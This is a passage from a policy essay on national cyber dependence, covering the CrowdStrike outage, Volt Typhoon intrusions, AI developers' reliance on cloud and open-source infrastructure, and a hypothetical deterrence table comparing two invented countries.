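CrowdStrike's mistake shows how far damage can spread from one supplier. A deliberate attack through the same supplier could do far more harm, because an attacker could erase data instead of just crashing computers. But the attacker would first have to take control of the company's update system, and the mistake does not show how easy that would be.

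China was largely unaffected because few Chinese organizations used CrowdStrike. A country that avoids American suppliers is therefore safer from their mistakes, though it still depends on the suppliers it uses instead.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is the American name for a group of Chinese state hackers that Microsoft exposed in May 2023. In February 2024, American agencies reported that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organizations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. Because many of the targets had little value for ordinary spying, the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. China denied involvement.

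The hackers routed their traffic through outdated home and office routers that no longer received fixes, and where they could, they used programs already installed on their victims' machines instead of their own malware. They stayed in the network of a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days.

According to the Wall Street Journal, Chinese officials made indirect remarks at a private meeting in December 2024 that their American counterparts took as an admission of the hacking and a warning over Taiwan. If the Americans understood them correctly, China was trying to use American digital dependence as a deterrent. Nobody has shown that the attempt changed American policy. It is unclear how much the hackers could have shut down, since access to a utility's office computers does not always give control of its pumps or power lines.

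### What AI developers depend on

The companies behind a country's lead in AI have similar weaknesses. In December 2024, a power failure at a cloud provider's data center disrupted ChatGPT for several hours. On November 18, 2025, a single oversized configuration file at Cloudflare, a supplier shared by two competing developers, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users. Neither incident was an attack, and neither is known to have harmed a model. The Iranian drone strikes of March 2026 did more lasting damage to Amazon's data centers.

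AI developers also rely on open-source code that they do not control. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug in an open-source library showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Most data centers run Linux, and an OpenAI model has built hundreds of working exploits for known flaws in the Linux kernel. A developer that finds kernel flaws has a strong reason to get them fixed, because its own servers may have them too.

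An attack on the cloud could also take away the defenders' best tool. A hospital that uses Claude to investigate a break-in loses that help if its connection fails, while an attacker running GLM-5.3 on its own chips can keep using its model. As a country's defenders come to depend more on hosted models, the few data centers that run those models become more valuable targets.

### Why weaker states may be more exposed

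Highly connected countries also gain the most from connectivity. IISS's *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* says that connectivity greatly benefits Britain's economy and armed forces but may make them more vulnerable. The economic benefits pay for security staff, backups and spare equipment. The Belfer Center finds that cyber power has mostly gone to countries that were already powerful.

The leading state's companies also tend to get the best models first, as happened with Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos 5, so they can check their own systems before most organizations elsewhere can.

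It is less certain that rich countries install patches faster, because American and European organizations are often slow too. But users of pirated software may get no updates at all. This helped the WannaCry attack spread in China in 2017, where a Chinese security company counted nearly 30,000 affected organizations.

A small country can also suffer badly from a cyberattack without being especially dependent on digital systems. In 2022, criminals locked the computers of Costa Rica's finance ministry and disrupted tax and customs systems for about two months. The government declared a national emergency and later received $25 million from the United States for cybersecurity. A US state hit by the same attack could have called on far more specialists within its own country.

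Relying on foreign suppliers adds a political risk. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy for about a week after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. The United States government has more influence over such decisions by Microsoft than India does, so American technology companies are a source of power for the country as well as a weakness.

### When dependence deters an attack

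Arden and Belmar are hypothetical countries, and all the figures below are invented. Arden has a strong cyber offense and depends heavily on its networks. Belmar has no strong offense and does not depend heavily on its networks. Arden is considering a cyberattack on Belmar. In purely material terms, the attack is worthwhile only if the gain is larger than the chance of successful retaliation multiplied by the damage that retaliation would do.

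| Situation | Arden's gain | Chance of successful retaliation | Damage to Arden | Expected damage | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belmar has no useful exploits | $2 billion | 5% | $20 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| Belmar has downloaded a capable model | $2 billion | 30% | $20 billion | $6 billion | No |
| Belmar has the model but cannot tell who attacked | $2 billion | 6% | $20 billion | $1.2 billion | Yes |
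| Belmar has the model, but Arden has patched and made backups | $2 billion | 30% | $6 billion | $1.8 billion | Yes |
| Belmar has the model, and the two are at war | $50 billion | 30% | $20 billion | $6 billion | Yes |

Arden depends equally on digital systems in the first two rows, but Belmar deters it only if Belmar can hit back. Open-weight models or a leak like the one behind WannaCry could give Belmar that ability within months. Arden therefore has the most freedom to attack early in its lead, although it would still do well to patch its own systems first in case Belmar catches up.

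Belmar's lack of computers also limits what Arden can gain. North Korea has few networks worth attacking, so even a figure of $2 billion may be too high. If Belmar attacks first, Arden can do little harm with a cyberattack in return. Bruce Schneier points out in *Book Review* that this would put pressure on the United States to respond by air or on the ground instead. A country like Belmar can therefore do more damage than it suffers in a cyber exchange and still provoke a war it would lose.

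Unlike Belmar, China has both a strong cyber offense and a very digital economy. An American attack could do it great harm, and it could do the same in return, so digital dependence gives both governments a reason for restraint. That restraint is likely to hold best in disputes over spying or trade. In a war over Taiwan, either government might decide to accept damage to its own power grid.
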